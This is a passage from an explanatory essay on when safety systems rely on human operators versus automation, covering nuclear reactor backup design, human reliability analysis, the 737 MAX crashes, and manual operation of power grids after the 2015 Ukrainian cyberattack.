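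The guide also limits what operators can do during that half hour. They may start a safety system early or step in if one fails. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. This is nearly the opposite of putting a person on the loop, because the operator can add protection but can't veto it.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why a designer might want such a restriction. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. The emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators believed that the system held too much water and cut the flow back within the first five minutes. Part of the core later melted. The risk of the restriction is that the automatic signal might be false. Designers can accept some false signals in a reactor because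 it can usually tolerate an unnecessary shutdown, but this reasoning does not extend to a weapon that would fire on a false signal.

Work outside the control room takes longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, as ONR quotes it, gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant as examples of the minimum times an analysis might use. ONR has not adopted the 60 minutes as a rule. If the control room sends someone to turn a valve, ONR's inspectors expect at least 30 minutes for the diagnosis, plus time for the phone call, the walk and turning the valve, so the total can exceed an hour.

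The half-hour rule has exceptions. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already handling the load, recognises the few things that can go wrong, and always responds by stopping the crane. The driver is already involved when the fault begins, so needs little time to notice and understand it. Workers at a chemical plant on a nuclear site may need to evacuate in less than 30 minutes, and the owner can claim a shorter time with suitable analysis. Owners of existing plants that can't meet the rule may still rely on early human action if they show why automation isn't reasonably practicable, and if the alarms are clear, the action is simple and the training is regular.

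The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, began with a similar purpose. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave designers simple timing tests for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how a plant calculates, validates and tracks the time for each manual action that has a deadline. This takes more work than applying a fixed half hour, but it can identify actions that need more than half an hour.

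### The odds of a correct diagnosis

A designer can use a threshold to decide whether to count on people at all. To compare a crew with a machine, a risk analyst also needs the probability that the crew will fail. The classic source is a 1983 Sandia National Labs report by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which engineers usually call NUREG/CR-1278. Its time-reliability curve shows the probability that a control-room team has still not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event, as a function of the time since a clear signal that something is wrong.

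| Time for diagnosis | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) | – |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | Factor of 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | Factor of 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | Factor of 10 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | Factor of 30 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 | Factor of 30 |

If a second abnormal event follows closely, the handbook shifts the early part of that event's curve ten minutes later, so after half an hour the chance of missing the event is still 1 in 100.

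In an invented example, a reactor loses its normal water supply and someone must start a backup pump within 14 minutes of the alarm. Starting the pump takes 4 minutes, which leaves 10 for diagnosis, and the table gives a 1 in 10 chance of failure. A larger tank that extends the limit to 34 minutes leaves 30 for diagnosis and cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000. An automatic starter might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when needed, which is called its probability of failure on demand. The crew would then be 100 times as likely to fail as the starter with the original tank, and equally likely with the larger one.

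The crew can also diagnose the fault correctly and then press the wrong button. SPAR-H, a simpler method that Kelly and Boring teach, starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in carrying out an action. Adding this to the example barely changes the total chance of error at 10 minutes but doubles it at 30. After 30 minutes, labelling the switch better helps more than allowing extra time to think.

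These powers of ten rest largely on judgement. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) found that only a few of the handbook's error probabilities came directly from nuclear plant data, and that many were its authors' expert estimates. French simulator experiments do give the curve some support, because their failure rates fell within its uncertainty bands and most were very close to the central line. The curve is therefore a reasonable guide for crews who meet familiar faults in a simulator, but weaker evidence about a crew that has settled on the wrong explanation.

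At Three Mile Island, operators took more than two hours to stop a leak through a valve that had stuck open. They thought it had closed because a panel light showed that it had received the command to close. The curve puts the chance of still being wrong after one hour at 1 in 10,000. SPAR-H multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10 when time is barely adequate, but by 50 when displays are missing or misleading. Multiplying by 50 raises the chance from its starting value of 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. Having half an hour to decide may not help if the instruments are wrong.

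Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, call a single generic curve an over-simplification, although their own Swiss plant, Gösgen, still uses one. They recalculated 25 operator actions with a method based on crew response times, which analysts can measure in simulators or estimate. The estimated chance of error fell by 89% for one action and rose to nearly twelve times the original for another, and the plant's calculated risk of core damage fell by about a third. Nothing at the plant had changed, so anyone who quotes one of these probabilities should say which method produced it.

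The newer American method, IDHEAS, assesses time separately from other causes of failure instead of using it as a proxy for them. In *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) have the analyst draw the steps a crew should follow and mark where each could go wrong. The crew might miss an important alarm, dismiss a correct reading or choose a poor strategy, and each type of failure gets its own probability. The analyst also estimates ranges for the time required and the time available, then works out how often the first will exceed the second.

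Suppose crews need 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and a bell-shaped distribution. If 25 minutes are available, the average crew has five minutes to spare, but about 16% of crews will be too late. If 30 minutes are available, about 2% will be too late. The older practice of comparing a single figure for the time needed with a single figure for the time available would have approved both time limits.

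The 2017 version of IDHEAS still relied on expert judgement, with a structured panel of specialists estimating the probabilities. The NRC has acknowledged that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions. A later version, IDHEAS-ECA, comes with a collection of human error data for calculating the probabilities, and the NRC has been exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA.

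### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a system that required pilots to decide far too quickly. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

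Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and begin to correct it within about four seconds. They would pull back on the control column, move the tail back with electric switches and, if necessary, cut off the motor that drove it. The assumption seemed reasonable because pilots already trained for a runaway tail motor. But a congressional investigation later reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

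The simulator tests also left out much of what the crews would have to understand. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The crews had to work out which of these problems mattered. MCAS also paused whenever a pilot used the electric switches and started again five seconds later, so it didn't look much like the continuous runaway they had trained for.

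The Lion Air captain pushed the nose back up more than 20 times without cutting off the motor that kept pushing it down. Boeing had not told airlines that MCAS existed. The evening before, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same plane. They cut off the motor and landed safely. The fault was survivable, but a safety case needs nearly every crew to succeed, and this one needed them to respond almost at once.

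The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the warnings that followed the first crash. They called for the cut-off about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. That is fast for people sorting through conflicting alarms, but about nine times as long as Boeing had assumed. By then the tail was well out of position, and the plane was gaining speed because the engines were still at take-off power. Cutting off the motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric switches that could have moved the tail back.

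That left a hand-turned trim wheel beside each pilot, which moves the tail through cables. The wheel works without software or electricity, but at high speed the force of the air on a badly positioned tail makes it very hard to turn. The first officer tried it and said it wasn't working. The crew then appear to have switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane hit the ground about six minutes after take-off. The wheel might have been enough earlier in the flight, when the plane was slower and the tail was closer to its normal position.

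## Why build a non-digital backup beside a computer that works better?

The trim wheel in the 737 MAX depended on a person's strength and timing, but a non-digital backup can also work automatically. Some nuclear power stations have hardwired circuits that shut down the reactor without any action by an operator.

The backup circuits are cruder than the computers beside them. Dorman (2022), writing as head of the NRC's staff in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, accepted that digital technology increases reliability and brings safety benefits. The argument for the backup is only that it is unlikely to fail at the same time and for the same reason as the computers.

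### Why a second computer may fail with the first

Engineers usually protect a system against broken parts by installing several copies. If a power supply burns out in one channel, the others keep working. But every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and in an emergency every copy receives much the same readings, so they can all go wrong together. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

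Suppose a reactor has two computer channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail together is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a fault that both channels share. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The chance of a shared failure is

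1% × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 million.

The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as first calculated, and the shared fault causes about 99% of those failures. A third identical channel would barely help, because it would have the same fault.

An independent hardwired backup that fails once in 1,000 demands changes the result much more:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 billion.

Adding the backup makes a total failure 1,000 times less likely, even though the backup is ten times as likely to fail as either computer. This calculation holds only if the backup fails independently of the computers. If all three systems rely on a sensor that fails once in 10 million demands, total failures will be at least that frequent, however good the circuits are.

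The 1% is also an assumption, and testing can't replace it with a measurement. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. For one in a billion, they would need about three billion. ONR (2024) adds that software errors can stay hidden for a long time and may surface only in very specific circumstances.

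A second team could write different software for the second channel, but this helps less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. Diversity, which means using different technologies for the same safety task, protects more than a second program does because a circuit with no software can't contain a software error.

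### The all-software reactor

The European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) became the main test of this argument. The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted it for British approval, and the assessment ran from 2008 to 2012. All its control systems used software, and they were identical to those of Flamanville 3, the EPR that EDF was building in Normandy. One platform, Teleperm XS, ran the main protection system. Another, SPPA-T2000, ran the ordinary plant controls and a second line of protection. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

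On 16 April 2009 the nuclear regulator, then part of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and now ONR, sent EDF and AREVA a formal objection that could have blocked approval. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* records the companies' claims that the common processing parts of the main platform would fail once in 100,000 demands, and those of the second platform once in 10,000. Nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than one in 10,000 for a computer-based system, and the French regulator's advisers used the same limit. The claim for the main platform was ten times beyond it.

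Multiplying the claims together gave one failure in a billion, which assumed that the two platforms shared no faults. HSE compared this with Sizewell B, an existing British reactor that pairs a computer with a hardware-based system, where the combined claim for the most frequent faults was one in 10 million. EDF and AREVA were claiming to do 100 times better with two computers, and as far as HSE knew, one of them had not been developed to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

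More cautious figures alone would not have solved the problem. EDF and AREVA had tried some in a sensitivity study, and the reactor's estimated risk rose close to or beyond the regulator's basic safety levels. HSE also objected that less important systems could send signals into the main protection system, which could allow faults to spread.

HSE suggested a hardware backup, pointing out that Olkiluoto 3, the EPR under construction in Finland, already had one, as did Sizewell B and the American AP1000 design. The companies were supplying the Finnish backup, so it would have been hard for them to argue that one was impracticable. They agreed to add a backup, to make the main protection system's network links one-way, and to lower their claims for both computers.

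The table shows the claims before and after. The last two columns are simple multiplication, and the 1% is again an assumption.

| Design | Main computer fails | Second computer fails | Hardwired backup fails | Everything fails, with no shared faults | Everything fails, if 1% of the main computer's failures also disable the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No backup | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10 million |
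| Revised | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 500 million |

With no shared faults, the revised design is no more reliable than the original. But a small shared fault makes the original 100 times worse and the revised design only twice as bad. With the revised design, the companies also no longer had to prove a claim about software that nobody knew how to prove.

Later in 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators issued a joint statement saying they had all found the same weakness and had asked EDF and AREVA to improve the design. Olkiluoto 3 kept its hardwired backup, and Hinkley Point C, the EPR now under construction in Somerset, is getting one. The design of Flamanville 3 was further along, so EDF duplicated some safety functions across the two existing computer systems instead.

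ONR describes the French solution as a different route to a similar outcome. The solution protects those functions against a fault in one platform. But it adds no technology that works without software, so it is weaker against the original worry, a fault that both platforms share.

### A backup that acts by itself

The British backup is the Non-Computerised Safety System. According to EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the design, the system is meant to bring the plant to a stable, non-hazardous state after a total loss of the computerised controls.

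The non-digital backup handles the urgent steps automatically. Sensors send their measurements to four sets of cabinets, each in a separate electrical division of the plant. Fixed circuits compare the measurements with preset limits. If measurements in at least two of the four divisions cross those limits, the system opens the breakers that supply power to the control rods, and the rods drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. The system can also trip the turbine and start some of the emergency equipment. Operators have a role only after the half hour that British designers normally allow before relying on human action. They can then use hardwired controls to keep the plant stable until the computers are working again.

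The backup's required response times had not been settled in 2012, but the companies stated that these would be no stricter than the main system's. A hardwired backup may therefore be a little slower than the computer it backs up and still be much faster than any operator.

Removing the software was not enough to make the backup independent. The backup receives its sensor readings through conditioning equipment, which turns raw signals into usable ones and also serves other control systems. A fault in that equipment could have given the computers and the backup wrong readings at the same time. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that the companies later proposed diverse conditioning equipment for the sensors. They also planned to have a different organisation design the backup's power supply modules.

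ONR's 2024 review goes too far in claiming that different technologies give assurance that common-cause failures "are eliminated from the design". If engineers miscalculated the temperature at which the reactor must shut down, for example, the computers and the hardwired circuits would all use the same wrong limit.

### What the backup cost and what it turned out to be worth

In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced delays and higher costs. It said that British regulations had required 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR wrote its review in response. Its conclusion that the changes were proportionate should be read with some caution because ONR was judging its own past decisions, but it does acknowledge several drawbacks.

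The hardwired backup was a significant change that took a lot of work to design, develop, test and approve, more than EDF and AREVA had expected. It also needed more building space and cooling. British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but EDF and AREVA never made that argument, even as the cost became clearer. ONR does not give a price for the backup, so nobody can work out from its review what each reduction in risk cost.

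The number of cabinets for the protection system doubled from 18 to 36, but ONR lists this increase under the ventilation changes, not the hardwired backup. NNB GenCo had analysed what would happen if cooling and other support systems failed after a reactor fault, and in 2015 it set up a task force to redesign them. The ventilation and backup changes overlap, because the ventilation redesign had to account for the new control equipment and the upgraded ventilation has its own non-computerised controls. ONR estimates that together the two changes added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works, so neither can explain much of the extra 25%.

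The backup also helps protect against hacking, though this played little part in the original argument. Its hardwired circuits have no program for an intruder to change. The system's one computerised part is a gateway that reports its condition to the operators' screens, over a link that carries information only outwards. Someone who took over the plant's computers might still cause a fault, but the hardwired system would take its own readings and shut the reactor down.

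ONR now considers this reason enough to have the backup, given the current cyber threat. It adds that the plant's software would need much more protection without the backup, so the backup might save money over the plant's life, though ONR gives no calculation. The security argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often software fails. An attacker looks for the rare combination of conditions that testing missed, so a low failure rate in ordinary use offers little reassurance.

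### What analog equipment does badly

Analog equipment is not better than digital equipment in general. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists accuracy, computing ability and fuller displays of plant conditions among the benefits of digital controls. A plant that used only analog equipment would lose these benefits and have some problems that computers largely avoid.

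Analog circuits, which may represent a pressure as a voltage, drift because their components change slightly with heat and age. If technicians set a circuit to act at 100 units, it might act at 98 or 103 a year later. A limit stored in software stays at 100, although the sensor feeding it can drift too. Technicians correct drift by recalibrating the equipment, but they could set it wrongly each time.

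A simple analog circuit may also fail without anyone noticing. The EPR's second computer system tests itself while it runs. A broken circuit that has nothing to do until an emergency may stay broken until the next manual test. For a single channel, roughly,

chance of failure on demand = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2.

The calculation divides by two because a hidden fault begins, on average, halfway between tests. A circuit that breaks once in 50 years and is tested once a year has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken when the plant needs it. Monthly tests reduce that to 1 in 1,200. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands therefore depends on the testing as much as on the circuit. At Hinkley Point C, the designers added a clock signal, a regular pulse that helps reveal failures during normal operation, and also require periodic tests.

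False trips are another drawback. The British backup acts when a signal disappears, so a broken wire counts as a call for shutdown. This is safe for the reactor, but it could put equipment through an unnecessary shutdown, which also costs money. The designers reduced the risk by duplicating the logic. Two-out-of-four voting helps too, because a single failed division can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

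The final signals to the breakers, by contrast, need power to act. A power cut inside the backup therefore won't stop the plant by mistake, but it could disable the backup, so each division has two power supplies.

Both analog and digital systems become obsolete. Analog parts and technicians who know how to repair them become hard to find, but digital platforms can age faster than the plants they control. By 2013 the EPR's second computer platform already faced obsolescence, and ONR made the companies revise its safety case before safety-related construction could start in Britain.

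These drawbacks all grow with the size of the backup. A backup with fewer functions has fewer circuits to recalibrate and test, and fewer that can cause a false trip.

### Different, but not necessarily hardwired

American policy also requires protection against common-cause failure, but it allows more choice in how to provide it. In the early 1990s, the NRC decided to treat common-cause failures of digital systems as possible but unlikely. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), the NRC classed such failures as beyond the accidents that a plant's main safety systems must be designed to handle, but still required a means of coping with them.

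Under the policy that followed in 1993, applicants had to analyze a digital common-cause failure during each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup that could perform the same function or a different one that would also keep the plant safe. The backup could be lower grade than the main safety equipment. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for critical functions, but the NRC did not require these to be hardwired.

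Industry found the policy inflexible. Shorthill and colleagues name slow licensing and common-cause failure as barriers to digital controls. The policy could also hurt safety if it discourages plants from replacing ageing equipment, since they may then keep the problems of analog controls without gaining any diversity.

In 2022 Dorman proposed letting applicants use risk analysis to show that they did not need a diverse automatic backup, but he kept a limit for the most important safety equipment. Because experience was "insufficient to establish confidence" in any figure for the probability of a digital common-cause failure, the staff could not approve a calculation in which better software design lowered that probability. Applicants would have to assume a pessimistic value and show that the plant could tolerate it.

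In an invented example, an event requires the digital protection system once every ten years, and analysts pessimistically assume that a shared fault disables it once in 1,000 demands. The system would then fail when needed once in 10,000 years. If other equipment prevents core damage in 999 of every 1,000 such failures, the added risk of core damage is one in 10 million a year, well below the one in a million that NRC guidance treats as very small. If the other equipment prevents it in only nine of every ten, the added risk is one in 100,000 a year, and the applicant would find it much harder to justify having no backup.

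The commissioners approved the change in May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) contains the new text. A plant must still have a diverse backup if a common-cause failure would add significant risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate. The backup can be automatic, or manual if operators have enough time.

The commissioners loosened the policy for control-room equipment more than their staff had asked. The staff had rejected an industry request to let applicants use risk analysis for this equipment too, because without independent displays and controls, operators could not run critical functions by hand after a digital failure. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows the commissioners' edits, including an added sentence that allows a different approach if the design is just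 as safe.

New reactors differ in their backup systems. Olkiluoto 3 and Hinkley Point C have hardwired backups, but Flamanville 3 relies on its two computer systems. In 2009, HSE listed the AP1000 as having a hardware-based backup. *Reactor Design Certification Updated by NRC* (gHale, 2026) reported in October that the NRC had renewed that reactor's American certification.

In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* proposed adopting a newer industry standard. The rule would require safety systems to address common-cause failures, but would treat the standard's methods for doing so as guidance.

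Owners of existing American nuclear plants can make some changes without the NRC's prior approval. Earlier guidance seemed to exclude digital replacements of the systems that shut down the reactor and start its emergency equipment. The NRC now calls that a "mistaken impression" and proposes, in a November 2026 draft, to remove the wording, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Owners would still have to assess common-cause failure in the software. But if a change didn't need prior approval, the NRC might not examine that assessment until the new system was already protecting the reactor.

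## Can power, water and other services be run by hand when their computers fail?

A reactor's hardwired backup mainly has to shut the reactor down, but people still need electricity and water when a utility's computers fail. The utility therefore needs equipment that works by hand and staff who know how to use it. Three Ukrainian electricity companies had both in December 2015, during the first cyberattack publicly known to have caused a blackout.

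### The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015

At about 3:30 pm on 23 December, control-room operators in western Ukraine saw their cursors start to move by themselves. Their keyboards and mice no longer worked, so they could only watch as intruders opened the circuit breakers at one substation after another. Attacks on three regional electricity companies began within 30 minutes of each other. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, the intruders operated breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

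The intruders did this with stolen passwords and the companies' own control software. They then tried to stop anyone from undoing it by wiping hard drives, changing passwords and setting backup power supplies to switch off. At one company they disabled the internal telephone server, which cut off calls to regional offices and substations. They also corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, and not even the manufacturer could repair them. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) explains that, without these converters, the operators could not have switched the power back on remotely even if their computers had worked.

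But the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported. Crews drove out, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had 30 substations go offline, which cut power to 80,000 customers, and it restored power to all of them by 6:56 that evening. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reported that the companies took between three and six hours to restore power.

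None of the companies had planned for their control systems being used against them. ICS-CERT credited the quick recovery to their experience of running the network by hand. They still had manual controls, but E-ISAC and SANS thought the companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough of their networks for someone to open breakers remotely.

Electricity distribution also tolerates the loss of its computers fairly well. SANS points out that a local network keeps delivering power without them until something changes, such as a breaker opening. The crews mostly had to reclose breakers at each site, which they could do because the attackers had left the breakers and lines largely undamaged. A water plant that has to keep adjusting its chemical doses would need much more continuous work.

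More than two months after the attack, the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the worst-hit companies ran in manual mode for months because they couldn't trust their networks. Customers had power during that time, but the companies had less warning of new faults and had to send someone to a site to switch anything.

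The circumstances were also favorable. The weather was unusually mild for December, hospitals and key government buildings had generators, and many residents were used to blackouts. The outage affected only a small share of Ukraine's consumers. A second attack hit Kyiv's grid in December 2016, and operators again had to switch to manual control.

### An American law about "retro" technology

In June 2016 a group of US senators led by Jim Risch and Angus King introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. Risch's office said the Ukrainian attack could have been worse if the country had not relied on manual technology, according to Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*. The senators worried that American utilities, which are generally more automated, would not have that protection.

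The *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to test how well "analog and nondigital" controls withstand remote attacks. It authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot with energy companies that volunteered, and $1.5 million for a working group and its reports (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2019). It gave no agency new power to regulate. Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill.

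The Department of Energy then formed a task force of utilities, manufacturers, researchers and officials. Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists what it produced:

- a National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy
- a searchable table of more than 75 security standards
- a model layout for the control networks of electricity companies, with versions for four uses such as substations and power stations
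- a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, including weaknesses that come from design and human factors

These are useful, but none of them is a test of analog controls. The bill called for a final report to Congress within two years of the first funding. In December 2025 the department's page still described that report as "coming soon", and no public copy appears to exist. Congress may have received one privately, but utilities can't use the pilot's results to find out how much protection an analog device would add.

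### Putting physical limits on the worst outcomes

Cyber-Informed Engineering means considering cyberattacks while designing equipment, when engineers can still change what a hijacked computer can do. Idaho National Laboratory developed a version for the most serious risks, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. A company first picks the few outcomes it could not tolerate, such as the loss of a transformer that takes a year or more to replace. It traces every device, supplier and employee that could contribute to each outcome. Next it works out how an attacker would cause the outcome, then changes the design so the attack fails even if the attacker controls the computers.

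The last step often uses quite old devices.

| Outcome to prevent | Physical limit | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank bursts | Relief valve | Pressure overcomes a spring and opens the valve | Waste the contents |
| A turbine spins itself apart | Mechanical overspeed governor | Weights on the shaft swing outwards and trip the steam valve | Stop production |
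| A large motor burns out from repeated starts | Time-delay relay | A hardwired timer blocks the next start until the motor has cooled | Keep the motor off |

The method also applies to the chlorine pump. Suppose a plant treats 10 million litres of water a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, which takes 20 kilograms a day. If the pump can deliver 200 kilograms a day at full speed, an intruder could raise the dose to 20 milligrams per litre. A pump physically limited to 40 kilograms a day would cap the dose at 4 milligrams per litre, the American limit for a yearly average, even if the intruder controlled its software.

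Even with the cap, the same pump can reach 8 milligrams per litre if the flow of water falls by half, so the plant still needs a way to cut the dose when the flow drops. The cap would also leave operators little room to add more chlorine if the source water became unusually dirty. Every physical limit restricts the owner as well as the attacker, so it makes sense to use these limits to prevent only a few outcomes.

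In 2017 a spokesperson for Idaho National Laboratory described a similar idea for the grid, which the laboratory called a "disrupter". The disrupter would place an analog zone between the network and the critical equipment, so an attacker would have to reach the equipment in person to affect it.

Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos and helped to investigate the Ukrainian attack, supported the idea but told Power Magazine it was not a complete solution. He thought analog devices could prevent attacks like Aurora, a 2007 test in which Idaho researchers wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands to its breakers, but not attacks that misuse a system's normal functions, as in Ukraine. The attackers there opened breakers, which operators also need to do, so no relief valve or governor could have stopped them. Physical limits would not have prevented the blackout,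 but they do protect the equipment that crews need to restore power by hand.

### Planning for months without outside help

By 2026 governments were asking operators to prepare for disruptions much longer than the Ukrainian blackout. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. CISA issued American guidance under the same name in May 2026. Intelligence agencies had warned, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that China might sabotage Western infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan.

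CISA tells operators to assume that in such a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the operational technology. It tells them to decide which customers are critical, such as military bases, and how much service those customers need, and then to plan to operate in isolation "for weeks to months". It also tells them to practise replacing broken systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

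An isolated plant still runs on its own controllers, so it needs less manual work than a plant run entirely by hand, but it does need some. If a controller used to receive its instructions from a regional dispatch centre, staff may now have to get them by telephone and type them in. The follow-up guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and interrupt communication with other utilities.

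The guide suggests disconnecting in steps. In its example, a fictional electricity company first blocks logins from staff at home, then remote access from its own offices, then every link between its office and industrial networks. Next it cuts the less important links to other industrial networks, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides beforehand what would trigger each step, so staff follow pre-authorised rules.

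Disconnecting a plant from the office network to protect it could stop the plant, because its controllers may get their clock signal or check passwords through a server on that network. The guide therefore recommends isolating all the vital systems together in a test, because isolating one at a time may not reveal every dependency. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

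Isolation also creates risks. Software goes without security updates, outside specialists can see less, and staff carry files in on memory sticks that may be infected. Some organisations can't fully isolate. A utility with sites spread over hundreds of kilometres may depend on a telecoms company's lines. For such cases, the guide recommends strong encryption and a plan for losing the connection. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers have often got in through trusted connections well before a crisis. His company sells access-control products, but his point is sound, and it is why the guidance pairs isolation with rebuilding and manual operation.

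CISA has begun trial assessments of how well individual operators could cope. Its regional offices are supposed to do much of this work, but they have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The agency has permission to hire 329 people to fill critical vacancies.

### What manual operation demands

Staffing is the most obvious limit. If crews share the work evenly,

hours to restore power = substations × hours per substation ÷ crews.

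Suppose ten crews each need 45 minutes per substation, including the drive. They can visit 50 substations in 3 hours 45 minutes, which is close to what happened in Ukraine. If an attack disconnects 500 substations, the same crews need 37.5 hours. Speaking about American utilities in 2016, Marty Edwards, then director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states.

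Staying in manual mode takes many more people than restoring the power once. Covering a single post around the clock takes about five employees, after allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, so staffing 50 substations would take about 250. *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, a 2015 paper by Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, recalled a utility worker called Fred, who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting whenever someone called. It suggested that the most important parts of the grid may need some "Freds" again, or else controls with no outside connection. Limiting this to the most important sites makes it more affordable, but the utility would then have to run the rest of its network with less supervision.

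People also lose skills they don't use, and seem to lose some faster than others. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of utility workers, an operator who hasn't closed a breaker by hand for years will probably remember how to move the handle, but is more likely to have trouble working out which breaker to close next and whether it is safe to close it.

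Written instructions could help staff run services by hand, provided they match the equipment. A procedure printed before the last upgrade may direct someone to a switch that no longer exists. Paper plans also have to include details that are easy to forget because staff normally look them up on a computer, such as telephone numbers and the locations of keys and valves.

Running by hand usually reduces output as well. In March 2019 ransomware locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Staff kept the smelters going with more manual work than usual. But the company reported at the time that output in the division that shapes aluminium into parts for buildings and cars fell to about half its normal level in the first days. After a week most of that division was back to 70% to 80% of normal, but its building-systems unit was still almost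 at a standstill. The company estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner in the first half of the year, or roughly $65 million to $75 million.

Many of Norsk Hydro's machines still worked, but staff had lost access to the computer systems that told them what to make. A company can have good manual controls and still lose production because its order book is on a locked server. Replacing ordinary computers can also take a long time. Testimony in the Senate committee's report describes a 2012 attack that wiped more than 35,000 hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which took over two weeks to recover.

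A factory can make fewer parts for a week, but the effect of lower output at a public service depends on whether it can choose whom to supply. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, noted that electricity and transport companies can favour some customers over others when capacity is short, but that water systems aren't designed to do this.

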